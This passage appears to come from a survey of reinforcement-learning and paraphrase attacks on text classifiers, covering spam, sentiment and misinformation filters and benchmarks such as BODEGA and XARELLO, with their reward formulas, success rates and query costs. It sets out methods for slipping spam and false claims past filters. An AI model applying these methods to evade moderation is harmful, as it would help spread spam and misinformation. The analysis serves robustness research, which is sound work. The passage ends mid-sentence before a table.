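An attack has to leave some words unchanged. A spam email is meant to get someone to click on a link, and the link won't work if the attack misspells the address. Sabir and colleagues therefore prevent their attack from changing web addresses in all four of their collections, along with names, email addresses and IP addresses in emails, and hashtags and user names in tweets.

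They train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later method related to REINFORCE that limits how far a single update can move the policy. They chose it because the number of possible edits is very large and big updates could make training unstable. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward, and its prediction serves as the baseline.

### A reward that counts errors

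A changed text reaches the victim model only if it scores above 0.60 on a similarity proxy and stays within limits on spelling and grammar errors. A text that fails any of these checks adds nothing to the reward. If a text passes but doesn't yet fool the classifier, it adds the relative drop in the classifier's confidence since the previous version. An edit with no effect on confidence therefore adds nothing to the reward, which avoids the misplaced credit in Zang and colleagues' design.

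For a text that does fool the classifier, Sabir and colleagues use a different formula:

reward = (D + M) / (s + g + c)

D is the relative drop in the classifier's confidence in the true label compared with the original text, M is the similarity score, s and g are the numbers of spelling and grammar errors per word, and c is the share of words changed. The attack then averages the rewards over all the texts the edit produced.

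If confidence has fallen by 70%, the similarity is 0.85, and s, g and c are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, the reward is 1.55 / 0.24, or about 6.5. Had the attack changed 5% of the words instead of 11%, with everything else the same, the reward would be 8.6. Had the similarity been 0.65 instead, the reward would be 5.6. Unlike Zang and colleagues' reward, this formula rewards preserving meaning, but it gives more weight to making few changes and few errors.

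### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Sabir and colleagues compared their attack with TextFooler and TextBugger, an older attack that tries both misspellings and word swaps. This table gives each attack's success rate on the training texts and, in brackets, the share of words it changed.

| Texts | ReinforceBug | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 39.35% (3.18%) | 33.80% (4.15%) | 44.88% (21.89%) |
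| Emails | 33.21% (11.09%) | 22.31% (10.60%) | 43.09% (46.64%) |
| Online comments | 31.22% (9.43%) | 21.00% (7.07%) | 42.11% (24.78%) |
| Tweets | 14.99% (11.29%) | 12.66% (11.89%) | 65.98% (24.74%) |

TextBugger had the highest success rate on all four, but Sabir and colleagues call its results an overestimate. It changed between 22% and 47% of the words, and on tweets it altered 97.67% of the web addresses. Its average similarity on tweets was 58.8%, below the 60% that every ReinforceBug text had to exceed, so many of its successes would have counted as failures under ReinforceBug's rules. The altered web addresses explain its success less well, because TextFooler altered 99.10% of them but fooled the classifier on only 12.66% of the tweets.

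TextFooler's 33.80% success rate on Yelp reviews is surprisingly low, given how easily it fooled Jin and colleagues' IMDB classifiers. Yelp is a different test, but its reviews are also opinionated, so the low rate suggests that TextFooler was run under tighter limits here or against a much tougher classifier. ReinforceBug's lead over TextFooler may therefore be weak evidence of how the two would compare elsewhere.

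Sabir and colleagues attribute TextFooler's failure on tweets to their many misspelt words, which have no synonyms. ReinforceBug can introduce misspellings, but it did only about two percentage points better. The average tweet in the collection has 15 words, some of them protected, so it will contain few of the common words that the policy has learned to edit. About one word in ten is already misspelt, and the spelling check covers the whole text, so the attack has less room to add errors.

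### What carries over to new texts

Sabir and colleagues trained the policy on 70% of each dataset and kept the other 30% for testing. On these new texts, ReinforceBug's success rate was 31.80% for emails, 30.16% for comments and 12.68% for tweets, slightly lower than on the training texts. On Yelp it rose to 46.19%. TextFooler, which involves no training, also did better on the new Yelp reviews, with 39.33%, so those reviews were probably just easier to attack. On the new tweets, ReinforceBug's lead over TextFooler shrank to less than 0.1 percentage points.

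The trained policy was also faster than TextFooler, taking between 37% and 50% less time across the four collections. It attacked the new Yelp reviews in 39 hours, compared with 64 for TextFooler. These figures don't include the time spent training the policy.

The edits probably carry over to new texts because a classifier relies on the same words across many texts. Changes to "click" and "deal" affected the labels of many emails, and changes to "great" and "best" made the Yelp classifier's output more negative. But the new texts came from the same collections as the training texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained on Yelp would work on film reviews from IMDB.

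In *A Universal Adversarial Policy for Text Classifiers*, Maimon and Rokach (2022) train a single policy to choose edits for all texts, so two reviews can end up with different synonym swaps. Earlier universal attacks on text mostly put the same string of words in front of every input, which looks unnatural. Maimon and Rokach report that after training on as few as 500 texts, their policy finds adversarial examples efficiently on new ones.

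The victim models they provide for IMDB are BERT, with 93.98% accuracy before the attack, and a smaller recurrent network, with 85.70%. The settings in their code suggest that they use deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward that will follow each edit and the attack usually makes the edit with the highest estimate. With 500 training texts, the program runs 25,000 episodes. If an episode is one attempt on one text, that is about 50 attempts per text, so an attacker who needs only a small collection of reviews may still need a very large number of queries.

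Zang and colleagues provide some evidence against reusing a learned policy. They also tried starting from a stored policy when the attacker could see confidence scores, and found the gain marginal compared with the extra time it took. A stored policy may help most when the victim model gives little feedback.

### What carries over to other models

An attacker can also take texts that fooled one classifier and submit them to another. Sabir and colleagues tested this on three other networks per task, and on average 46% of ReinforceBug's texts fooled the new network, compared with 37% for TextFooler and 32% for TextBugger. ReinforceBug's rate was 34% to 37% on Yelp and reached 72.2% on online comments. The attack may not have caused some of the errors on comments, since one of the three networks had a balanced accuracy of only 69.05% on unaltered comments.

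This tests whether finished texts transfer, not whether the policy itself can be reused against a new classifier. Zang and colleagues' label-only attack reuses a policy but keeps training it against the new classifier. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) also moves policies between classifiers, but it measures the benefit by the classifiers' accuracy after training on the altered texts.

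### How much the learning adds

We can't tell from the savings in queries how much of an attack's strength comes from reinforcement learning, because the learned attacks also differ from the older ones in other ways. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their attack on natural language inference, both with and without training. In this task, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

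Their policy learns only which replacement to use. The attack finds the words worth changing with much the same deletion test as TextFooler. A version of BERT then proposes replacements from its full vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments, and the attack tries up to 40 for each position. Training adjusts only about 0.6 million of BERT's 109.5 million parameters. *The Silent Saboteur*, a 2025 attack on retrieval systems, also finds the position first and uses a learned policy only to choose the substitute.

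Even without training, this attack cut the victim model's accuracy to 5.73%, 3.00% and 2.10% on three test sets. Training lowered these figures to 2.03%, 0.90% and 0.80%. That removed 62% to 70% of the remaining correct answers, but the untrained language model and the search had already caused most of the drop in accuracy. With training, the average number of queries fell from 18 to 13 on the first set and from 32 to 16 on the third, but rose from 14 to 15 on the second. These averages don't include the queries made in training.

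Chen and colleagues' reward can combine the drop in the classifier's confidence with a similarity score, but the final version gives the similarity score a weight of zero. They also use no synonym list, so the attack preserves meaning mainly by making few edits. Similarity still rose with training, from 0.60 to 0.65 on the first set, perhaps because the trained attack needed to change fewer words. In one of their examples, the attack replaces a full stop with a "g", which any reader would take for a typo. But changing a single word can also change the correct label. "A man is playing an instrument" follows from "A man is playing a guitar", but it no longer does if the attack replaces "an instrument" with "a piano".

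## Attacks that learn to rewrite the whole sentence

An attack that swaps single words keeps a sentence's structure. It can turn "The plot was dull" into "The plot was slow" but not into "The story dragged". Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator could in principle write either, because it produces a whole new text and is rewarded for the result. An earlier experiment with this design, in 2017, went badly. Two research groups tried it again in 2024 with language models that could already paraphrase, and had much more success.

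### An autoencoder against a spam filter

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a generator to rewrite spam emails so that a spam filter would let them through. The generator started out as an autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into lists of numbers and then reconstructs the text from them. Wong trained it on a collection of spam and ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. A second copy, which stayed fixed, served as the judge of similarity. It turns the original and the rewritten email into vectors and measures their cosine similarity. The reward is a weighted sum:

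r = λ × P(not spam) + (1 − λ) × similarity

Wong tried values of λ from 0.5 to 0.95. The victim model was a Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how common each word is in spam and in ordinary email, then combines that evidence, ignoring word order. Wong chose it because experts said real spam filters use this type most often. It was 96.0% accurate, even though Wong had cut every email to 30 words and replaced all but 4,628 distinct words with a marker for "unknown".

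The generator made spam look slightly less like spam to the filter. In an email advertising software, it changed "now we have more fresh version of program" to "we have have your version of programs". The filter's probability that the email was not spam rose from 0.00008 to 0.002, still far below the 0.5 needed to change the label. For a life insurance advertisement, the probability rose thirteenfold but stayed below one in a thousand trillion. Wong prints selected examples and gives no averages, so the typical effect may have been smaller.

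The reward may have been part of the problem, because it gave the generator almost no credit for partial progress. Naive Bayes adds up the log-odds contributed by each word, and measured in log-odds, the software email had moved about a third of the way to a changed label. But the reward uses the probability itself, which hardly changes until the label is close to flipping. With λ at 0.5, the rise in probability from 0.00008 to 0.002 added only about 0.001 to the reward, and a drop of 0.002 in similarity would have cancelled it.

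Training was also unstable. In every run, the output deteriorated and then collapsed into a few repeated words within one to four passes through the 1,717 training emails, so Wong couldn't measure a success rate. Before collapsing, the generator tended to write strings of words from Enron's business emails, such as "consulting", "agenda" and "bids", that had nothing to do with the original. The weighted-sum reward allows this shortcut. At λ = 0.8, an exact copy of a spam email gets a reward of about 0.2, while an unrelated text that completely fools the filter gets about 0.8.

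Wong then tried training on only the 171 spam emails that the filter was least sure about. The generator collapsed again, but before it did, one email crossed the threshold, with its score going from 0.008 to 0.984. The sender of the original claimed to be the son of a late president. The new version ended in "president - president president ceo", so it was not a paraphrase.

### Starting from a paraphraser

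Wong's generator was an autoencoder, which learns to copy its input, so it could find new wordings only by chance. Both attacks from 2024 instead start from versions of T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another, that were trained to paraphrase. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing paraphraser. For *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad trained their own from FLAN-T5, a variant of T5 that follows instructions. They collected 560,550 pairs of paraphrases but kept only 96,073, discarding pairs that shared more than half their words or had the shared words in much the same order. Without this filtering, the model might have learned to produce near-copies.

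Paraphrases sometimes change a classifier's label even when the paraphraser wasn't trained to attack it. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026), sentiment classifiers gave 11.5% to 17.7% of ordinary AI paraphrases a different label from the original. Some of these changes corrected a mistake, so not all of them would count as adversarial examples. But they suggest that a paraphraser will earn some reward from the start of training, which Wong's generator rarely did.

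Reinforcement learning can still ruin a good paraphraser, so both attacks subtract a penalty for drift from the reward. Each attack keeps an unchanged copy of the original paraphraser and compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the words in each text the model in training writes. If the new version makes each word twice as probable on average, the drift is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is the drift multiplied by a fixed weight. The average drift over many texts is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

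### Two texts that imply each other

Kassem and Saad call their method Targeted Paraphrasing via RL. It uses a variant of PPO, the algorithm behind ReinforceBug, that also stops the model from choosing very improbable words. Before subtracting the drift penalty, the reward is

r = 0.5 × (1 − P) + 0.5 × M

where P is the probability the victim model gives to the true label and M is the mutual implication between the two texts. Another language model estimates how likely it is that the original implies the paraphrase and that the paraphrase implies the original, and M is the average of the two. Kassem and Saad chose this measure because a common similarity proxy gives a high score to "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop", which report different purchases.

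Because M averages the probabilities that each text implies the other, a high probability in one direction can offset a low one in the other. "The film is good and often brilliant" implies "The film is good", but the reverse doesn't hold. If the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.10, M is 0.54. Suppose the shorter version lowers the classifier's confidence in the true label to 0.30. Its reward is then 0.62, while a faithful paraphrase with an M of 0.96 that leaves confidence at 0.90 gets only 0.53. Kassem and Saad later discard texts with an M below 0.5, but this would not remove the shorter version. If the labels distinguish "positive" from "very positive", dropping "often brilliant" could change the correct label.

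They tested the method on four tasks:

- sentiment analysis of film reviews, using SST-2 and a related dataset, SST-5, which has five labels from very negative to very positive;
- sorting news by topic, using AG's News;
- detecting offensive tweets;
- detecting hate speech in posts from a white supremacist forum.

The victim models were two sizes of BERT, two sizes of its successor RoBERTa, and one size of the newer DeBERTa. Their accuracy was between 34.7% and 41.5% on the trained paraphraser's texts and between 63.4% and 89.8% on texts from the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning. Training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two ranges may cover different tasks. The untrained paraphraser's texts failed the mutual implication filter on several datasets. Training failed in one case, against the smaller BERT on hate speech, where the paraphraser collapsed and never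 learned to fool the classifier.

### Using the attack to improve the classifier

Kassem and Saad mainly wanted to improve classifiers. They had the attack rewrite each classifier's training texts, discarded rewrites with low mutual implication, added the rest to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Accuracy on the ordinary test texts rose in 19 of 23 combinations of classifier and dataset and fell in the other four. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 2.8, with an average gain of about half a point. They used the same random seed throughout, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

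Much of this gain may come from paraphrasing in general. On SST-5 and AG's News, Kassem and Saad also trained classifiers on the output of the untrained paraphraser. Classifiers trained on the attack's texts were more accurate in seven of nine comparisons, but only by about a quarter of a point on average.

The classifiers improved more on rewritten test texts, by about eight points on average, but still mislabelled more than half of them. A later paper, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), covers models that score texts, including those that rank search results. Training on paraphrases made these models only slightly and inconsistently more robust, and it made ranking models more vulnerable to some word-level attacks.

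### No reward for a text that fails the checks

Roth and colleagues give a rewritten text no reward unless it passes five automatic checks, mostly of meaning and grammar, so that fooling the classifier can't make up for a loss of meaning. If the text passes, the reward is 35 times the drop in the classifier's confidence in the true label, up to 10. Wong's strings of business words would probably have earned nothing under this rule.

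The attack then subtracts a baseline and 0.4 times the drift from the reward, and uses REINFORCE with the result to make the paraphrase more or less likely. Each original text has its own baseline, which is the average reward of the model's last 48 paraphrases of that text. Suppose a paraphrase passes the checks and lowers confidence from 95% to 75%. Its reward is 35 × 0.20 = 7. If the baseline is 4 and the drift is 0.69, the training signal is 7 − 4 − 0.28 = 2.72. If the same paraphrase had failed a check, its reward would have been 0 and the signal −4.28, making the model less likely to write it.

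Wong used a single running average as the baseline for all emails. An email that the filter classified as spam with high confidence would then tend to score below average even when rewritten well, and one that easily got past the filter would tend to score above average even when rewritten poorly. With a separate baseline for each text, the model learns from how a paraphrase compares with other paraphrases of the same text.

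A drop of 29 percentage points in the classifier's confidence is enough to reach the reward's limit of 10, so a paraphrase that lowers confidence from 95% to 66% earns the full reward although the label hasn't changed. Vijayaraghavan and Roy's reward has the opposite problem, since it keeps rising long after the label has flipped. The limit doesn't seem to have hurt the attack much, perhaps because a paraphrase that lowers confidence that much often changes the label too.

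The drift penalty is mild by comparison. The model would lose one point of reward only if it made its words, on average, about twelve times as probable as the original paraphraser did.

### Success with 48 attempts

Roth and colleagues tested the attack on two sentiment datasets, Rotten Tomatoes (extracts from film reviews) and Financial PhraseBank (fragments of financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative). They used only short texts that the victim model had labelled correctly, which left 359 test texts from the first and 159 from the second. The attack generates 48 candidates for each text and succeeds if the victim model mislabels at least one that passes the checks.

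In one successful attack, "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" became "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million". The classifier changed its label from negative to neutral, although both sentences report the same fall in sales.

The success rate depended heavily on how the attack chose its candidates. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. Beam search builds the 48 most probable texts it can find, and its two diverse versions make the candidates differ more from one another. The ranges below cover training with less and more randomness.

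| Choice of candidates | Untrained: Rotten Tomatoes | Untrained: Financial PhraseBank | Trained: Rotten Tomatoes | Trained: Financial PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 30.6% | 20.8% | 41.8–46.8% | 72.3–83.6% |
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.3% | 85.5% | 82.4–88.1% |
| Beam search, low diversity | 20.6% | 13.2% | 43.2–57.7% | 79.3–79.9% |
| Beam search, high diversity | 24.5% | 21.4% | 37.3–66.0% | 76.1–77.4% |

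The trained paraphraser's best success rates were 85.5% on Rotten Tomatoes and 88.1% on Financial PhraseBank, both with beam search. Before training, beam search was the worst method, probably because an ordinary paraphraser's most probable outputs are close to copies. Training makes successful wordings more probable, so beam search finds many of them. Comparing beam search before and after training therefore slightly exaggerates the gain. The untrained paraphraser's best rates were 30.6% and 21.4%, using other ways of choosing candidates, so training raised the best rates about threefold and fourfold.

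Roth and colleagues give the highest success rates as 61.9% and 82.0% in their text, but as 85.5% and 88.1% in their table. They use the higher figures again when they compare their attack with others. The lower figures may be left over from an earlier draft or be averages over several runs, but Roth and colleagues don't explain the difference.

All these rates depend on automatic checks. In a small test on Financial PhraseBank, people gave the original label to only 59% of the trained paraphraser's texts.

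### Against attacks that swap words

Roth and colleagues also ran nine word-swapping searches under the same checks. The table shows four of them, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes | Financial PhraseBank |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
| Genetic search over near-synonyms | 86.9% (512) | 76.1% (860) |
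| Search that replaces, adds and deletes words | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

With a similar number of queries, the paraphraser clearly beat both TextFooler and BAE. The search that used the most queries had a higher success rate than the paraphraser, by about eight points on Rotten Tomatoes and three on Financial PhraseBank, but it used 20 to 28 times as many queries per text. It also stopped at the first success, whereas the paraphraser found an average of 19.6 working versions of each film review extract and 27.6 of each financial fragment. Roth and colleagues didn't test the untrained paraphraser with a thousand candidates, which would have shown how much of the advantage an attacker could get just by trying more paraphrases.

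The query counts don't include training. Each pass through the 2,972 Rotten Tomatoes training texts takes up to 49 queries per text, one for the update and 48 for the baseline, or about 146,000 in all. The search that used the most queries needed about 350,000 to attack the whole test set. Three training passes at the maximum rate take more than that, and Roth and colleagues allowed up to 100. Training is worthwhile only for an attacker who has many thousands of texts to alter or needs each new text altered quickly. Once trained, the paraphraser can write an adversarial example in milliseconds.

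### The best of three runs

Roth and colleagues trained each version of the attack three times and reported the test result of the run that did best on separate validation texts. Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. In a later analysis they kept the best two runs for each way of choosing candidates, because some runs had failed to train properly. An attacker could also train several times and keep the best run, but would need computing time for all of them, and each run took about 4 to 64 hours on one graphics processor.

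This variation also makes differences within the table hard to interpret. On Rotten Tomatoes, more randomness in training raised the success rate of low-diversity beam search from 43.2% to 57.7% but lowered that of high-diversity beam search from 66.0% to 37.3%. These opposite effects have no obvious explanation, so they may be due to chance.

Their third experiment is more reliable in this respect because it averages three runs. The classifier sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. The trained paraphraser succeeded on 95.8% of questions against BERT and 97.9% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The untrained paraphraser reached 42.2% and 47.4%, and the search that used the most queries reached 91.2% and 94.1%. But BAE also reached 88.5% and 89.3% with only about 30 queries per question, so these classifiers were easy to fool.

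Changing a single word can also change a question's type. Roth and colleagues present "How does one find Rider College?" as a successful attack on "Where does one find Rider College?" The classifier labeled the new question as being about an abbreviation, which is certainly wrong. But the new question could be a request for directions instead of a location, in which case the original label would be wrong too.

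It is also unclear whether the method works on longer texts. Roth and colleagues excluded texts of more than 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) because their paraphraser was trained on texts of about that length. Raising the limit to 48 made no noticeable difference, but a typical IMDB review is several times longer.

### Work since 2024

No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a large language model to paraphrase text to fool a sentiment or topic classifier. *StealthRL* (2026) uses similar training against detectors of machine-written text, and *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025) uses it to rewrite texts so that they reveal less about people but keep their meaning. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a model that rewords test questions so that one language model gets them wrong while others keep their original answers.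 The rewording model learns from paraphrases that have already worked and doesn't use REINFORCE or PPO.

Attackers may also have less need for training now that language models can respond to feedback directly. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models paraphrased statements to change whether a classifier labeled them truthful or deceptive. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. By comparison, Roth and colleagues' attack submits 48 candidates per text even after training.

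## Tests that imitate attacks on misinformation filters

Most of the attacks described so far targeted classifiers that few people have a reason to fool, such as those for film reviews or news topics. But someone spreading false news may reword a post and try again if a platform's filter blocks it. Piotr Przybyła, of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, has led a series of studies that imitate this situation.

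### Four tasks and four victims

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that label texts as credible or non-credible. It has four tasks:

- hyperpartisan news, where an article counts as non-credible if journalists rated its outlet as strongly biased;
- propaganda, where a sentence from a news article counts as non-credible if experts marked any of 14 propaganda techniques in it, such as flag-waving;
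- fact checking, where the text is a claim followed by passages from Wikipedia, and counts as non-credible if the passages refute the claim;
- rumours, where a Twitter thread counts as non-credible if its first post spread a rumour from an unreliable source.

The news labels describe outlets rather than individual articles. An altered article therefore has no correct label of its own, and it is hard to say what kind of edit would change its label.

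The attacks target four classifiers that Przybyła and colleagues trained: a small recurrent network with about a million parameters, BERT, and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma, the larger of which has 7 billion parameters. The classifiers are good at fact checking but poor at spotting propaganda, where their F-scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) range from 0.49 to 0.68.

The attacker sees the victim classifier's label and confidence score and can submit any number of texts, though BODEGA counts the queries. In the untargeted setting, any change of label is a success, even if the original label was wrong, so an attack can get credit for correcting the classifier. This probably happens often with propaganda. The targeted setting uses only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged, which is closer to what someone trying to get past a filter would face.

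### Working out a BODEGA score

Attack papers usually set a minimum similarity and report how many texts succeed. It is hard to know where to set that minimum, so BODEGA makes similarity part of the score:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the victim classifier changed its label and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Character similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text.

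One attack on the recurrent network started with a 131-character sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left", which the network classified as propaganda with 94.76% confidence. On the 26th try, the attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the label changed to not propaganda, with 54.65% confidence. The replacement takes six single-letter edits, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. If BLEURT gave a semantic similarity of 0.85 (an invented figure), the score would be 1 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 0.81. If the label had not changed, the score would be 0.

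The swap changes how the two halves of the sentence relate. But the word "hysteria" is still there, and anyone who read the original as propaganda would probably read the altered version the same way.

The benchmark reports the average score over about 400 texts per task. An average of 0.5 can mean that half the attacks succeeded with tiny changes or that all succeeded with large ones.

The score can also be high when the label should have changed. One fact-checking example pairs the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986 with a Wikipedia passage that supports it. An attack changed the year in the claim to 1987. The character similarity was above 0.99, but the passage now contradicts the claim, so a classifier is right to switch from credible to non-credible.

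Przybyła and colleagues found this example when they read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task, all from attacks on the recurrent network. They judged that 82.5% of the 80 texts kept their original meaning well enough. The changes were too large in 8 of the 20 rumour threads, 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts, one news article and no propaganda sentences. Since these were the best texts by the automatic score, the share that kept their meaning is probably lower among all successful attacks.

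More accurate classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. In the targeted setting, the best attack on fact checking scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma model, although Gemma was more accurate at fact checking. Gemma was also slightly easier to fool than BERT on propaganda and rumours, but it was much harder to fool on news, where the best attack scored 0.31 against Gemma and 0.57 against BERT.

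### An attack that learns from earlier attempts

The strongest attack in most of these tests was BERT-ATTACK, which finds influential words and replaces them with words that BERT suggests. It treats each text separately, without using what worked on earlier ones. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) built XARELLO, an attack that trains against one classifier and applies what it learned to later texts. They were thinking of organisations that spread misinformation for years and come to know a platform's filter.

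XARELLO uses Q-learning, as Maimon and Rokach's universal policy seems to. Its estimate for each edit, called Q, covers the reward for the edit itself and the rewards for the edits that could follow it. Training works as follows:

1. BERT proposes 20 replacements for each token in the text, so a sentence of 30 tokens offers 600 possible edits.
2. A neural network estimates Q for every one of them.
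3. The attack makes the edit with the highest Q or, some of the time, a random edit. All edits are random at first, but the share falls to 10% during the first 30% of training.
4. It submits the new text to the victim, computes the reward and stores the result in a memory of up to 4,000 past edits.
5. After every 16 new edits, it draws 16 from memory at random and adjusts the network so that its estimates fit them better.

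The reward is 1 if the victim changes its label. Otherwise it is the drop in the victim's confidence in the original label since the previous version of the text. (Trying to replace a token that isn't part of the text, such as padding, costs 1.) The network's estimate for an edit should then match

r + 0.5 × (highest Q available after the edit)

where r is the reward.

Suppose the victim classifier is 95% confident that a sentence is propaganda, and the attack can make one of two edits. The first would lower this confidence to 70%, for a reward of 0.25, and the second would lower it to 60%, for a reward of 0.35. After the first edit, the network predicts that one more change will flip the label, so the highest Q is 1. After the second, the highest Q is only 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the targets are 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 for the first edit and 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40 for the second.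 The attack therefore learns to choose the first edit, although it lowers the victim's confidence less.

In training, XARELLO makes five attempts on each text, with up to five edits per attempt, and goes through the collection 20 times. The network then stays fixed. On a new text, the attack makes up to 200 edits over 18 attempts, or up to 1,000 edits if the text is a news article or a rumour thread. It lowers the value of edits it has already tried so the attempts differ.

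As in Zang and colleagues' attack, the reward does not measure meaning. If replacing "only" with "also" flips the classifier's label for the false claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica, the attack earns the full reward of 1, even though the new claim may well be true.

### What the training achieved

The table gives average scores over the four tasks in the targeted setting, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

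| Victim | BERT-ATTACK | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.573 (217) | 0.497 (227) | 0.660 (84) |
| BERT | 0.445 (357) | 0.350 (349) | 0.492 (244) |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.508 (342) | 0.499 (210) | 0.634 (111) |

Comparing XARELLO with and without training isolates the effect of learning better than most of the earlier experiments do, because nothing else changes. Training raised the score against every victim and cut the number of queries by 30% to 63%. The recurrent network was the most vulnerable victim by Przybyła and colleagues' own averages, although they say it was Gemma. Gemma was easier to fool than BERT, perhaps because the training sets were small for a network of Gemma's size.

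XARELLO did best on short texts. Its edits got every false claim that BERT had caught past the classifier, with an average of 8 queries. BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 62% of those claims and needed an average of 207 queries. On news articles, XARELLO did worse than BERT-ATTACK, fooling BERT on 47% of them compared with 95%. A long article has up to about 10,000 possible edits, and five edits rarely change its label, so XARELLO seldom earned the full reward during training.

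The query counts exclude training. With 3,200 fact-checking texts, 20 passes and between 5 and 25 queries per text, training takes between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. XARELLO then uses about 200 fewer queries per claim than BERT-ATTACK, so an attacker would have to alter at least 1,600 claims, and perhaps 8,000, before it needed fewer queries overall. Przybyła and colleagues argue that a platform is more likely to let a user send 5 similar messages than 133. That is true of the attack itself, but the platform would first have to allow hundreds of thousands of practice messages.

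They also read 67 propaganda sentences that got past BERT after XARELLO's edits. Many contained non-words, because the attack often replaces pieces of words. "Worsen" became "badn", which makes little sense, while "hypocritically" became "hypoclipically", which a reader might not notice. Other edits made the language milder, turning "that type of injustice" into "that type of work" and "vicious comments" into "comments". These milder wordings may be a bigger problem than the typos. If the word "vicious" made the sentence propaganda, the sentence without it isn't propaganda and the classifier's new label is correct, but nobody relabelled the sentences to check.

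### Six teams and their human judges

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes InCrediblAE, a contest in which six teams attacked the BODEGA tasks and a fifth task on COVID-19 tweets. The target classifiers were the recurrent network, BERT and a version of RoBERTa that the organisers had trained on successful BERT-ATTACK texts to make it more robust. The organisers revealed the RoBERTa model only a week before the deadline. None of the entries in the overview used reinforcement learning. They mostly searched for word swaps or for character changes, such as replacing a letter with a lookalike.

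The organisers ranked the teams by BODEGA score and then had people check 100 successful attacks from each team. These were attacks on the RoBERTa classifier in the fact-checking task, where the organisers expected small edits to matter most. One contestant and one organiser compared each altered text with its original and decided whether it kept the meaning, changed it, or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements. The first two agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

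| Team | Main changes | Label changed | Semantic similarity | Meaning kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | characters and split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

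All the figures are for attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task. The last column is the share of texts whose label changed, multiplied by the share of those that kept their meaning. By that measure MMU_NLP had the best attack, although it came fifth of six in the overall automatic ranking. OpenFact and TextTrojaners came first and second in that ranking, but about nine in ten of their successful attacks changed the text's meaning.

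The semantic similarity score, BLEURT, barely reflected this loss of meaning. TextTrojaners' texts scored as closer to the originals than MMU_NLP's, but people found that 7% of TextTrojaners' texts kept their meaning, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's. The word-swapping attacks often changed dates, places and names. Changing a date has little effect on the BLEURT score, but in fact-checking the whole claim may depend on the date.

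The judges rated meaning, which can change while the correct label stays the same. For example, if a film is dated 1986 in the passage and 1990 in the claim, an attack that changes 1990 to 1991 alters the claim's meaning but leaves it false. The share of texts that kept their correct label could therefore be higher than the table suggests. The results for word swaps are probably also worse here than they would be for news or propaganda, where a single name or number matters less.

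The high ratings for character changes are also limited evidence, because the judges saw the differences highlighted and decided only whether the meaning was the same. The organisers point out that readers might refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted or suspicious, but nobody measured this.

### Rewording with at most 50 queries

TextTrojaners' attack on RoBERTa averaged more than 15,000 queries per rumour thread, which probably no platform would allow. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) set a limit of 50 queries, based on estimates that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user.

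The TREPAT attack does not use reinforcement learning. A language model with 7 billion parameters rewords the text piece by piece. The simple version submits these rewordings as they are. The full version splits them into separate changes, such as replacing "rise of" with "surge in", and searches for a combination that flips the classifier's label, keeping the five best candidates at each stage. It can therefore use fewer changes than the language model proposed.

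The table shows the share of texts whose label changed under attacks on the larger Gemma model, with the BODEGA score in brackets. Any change of label counts, as in the untargeted setting.

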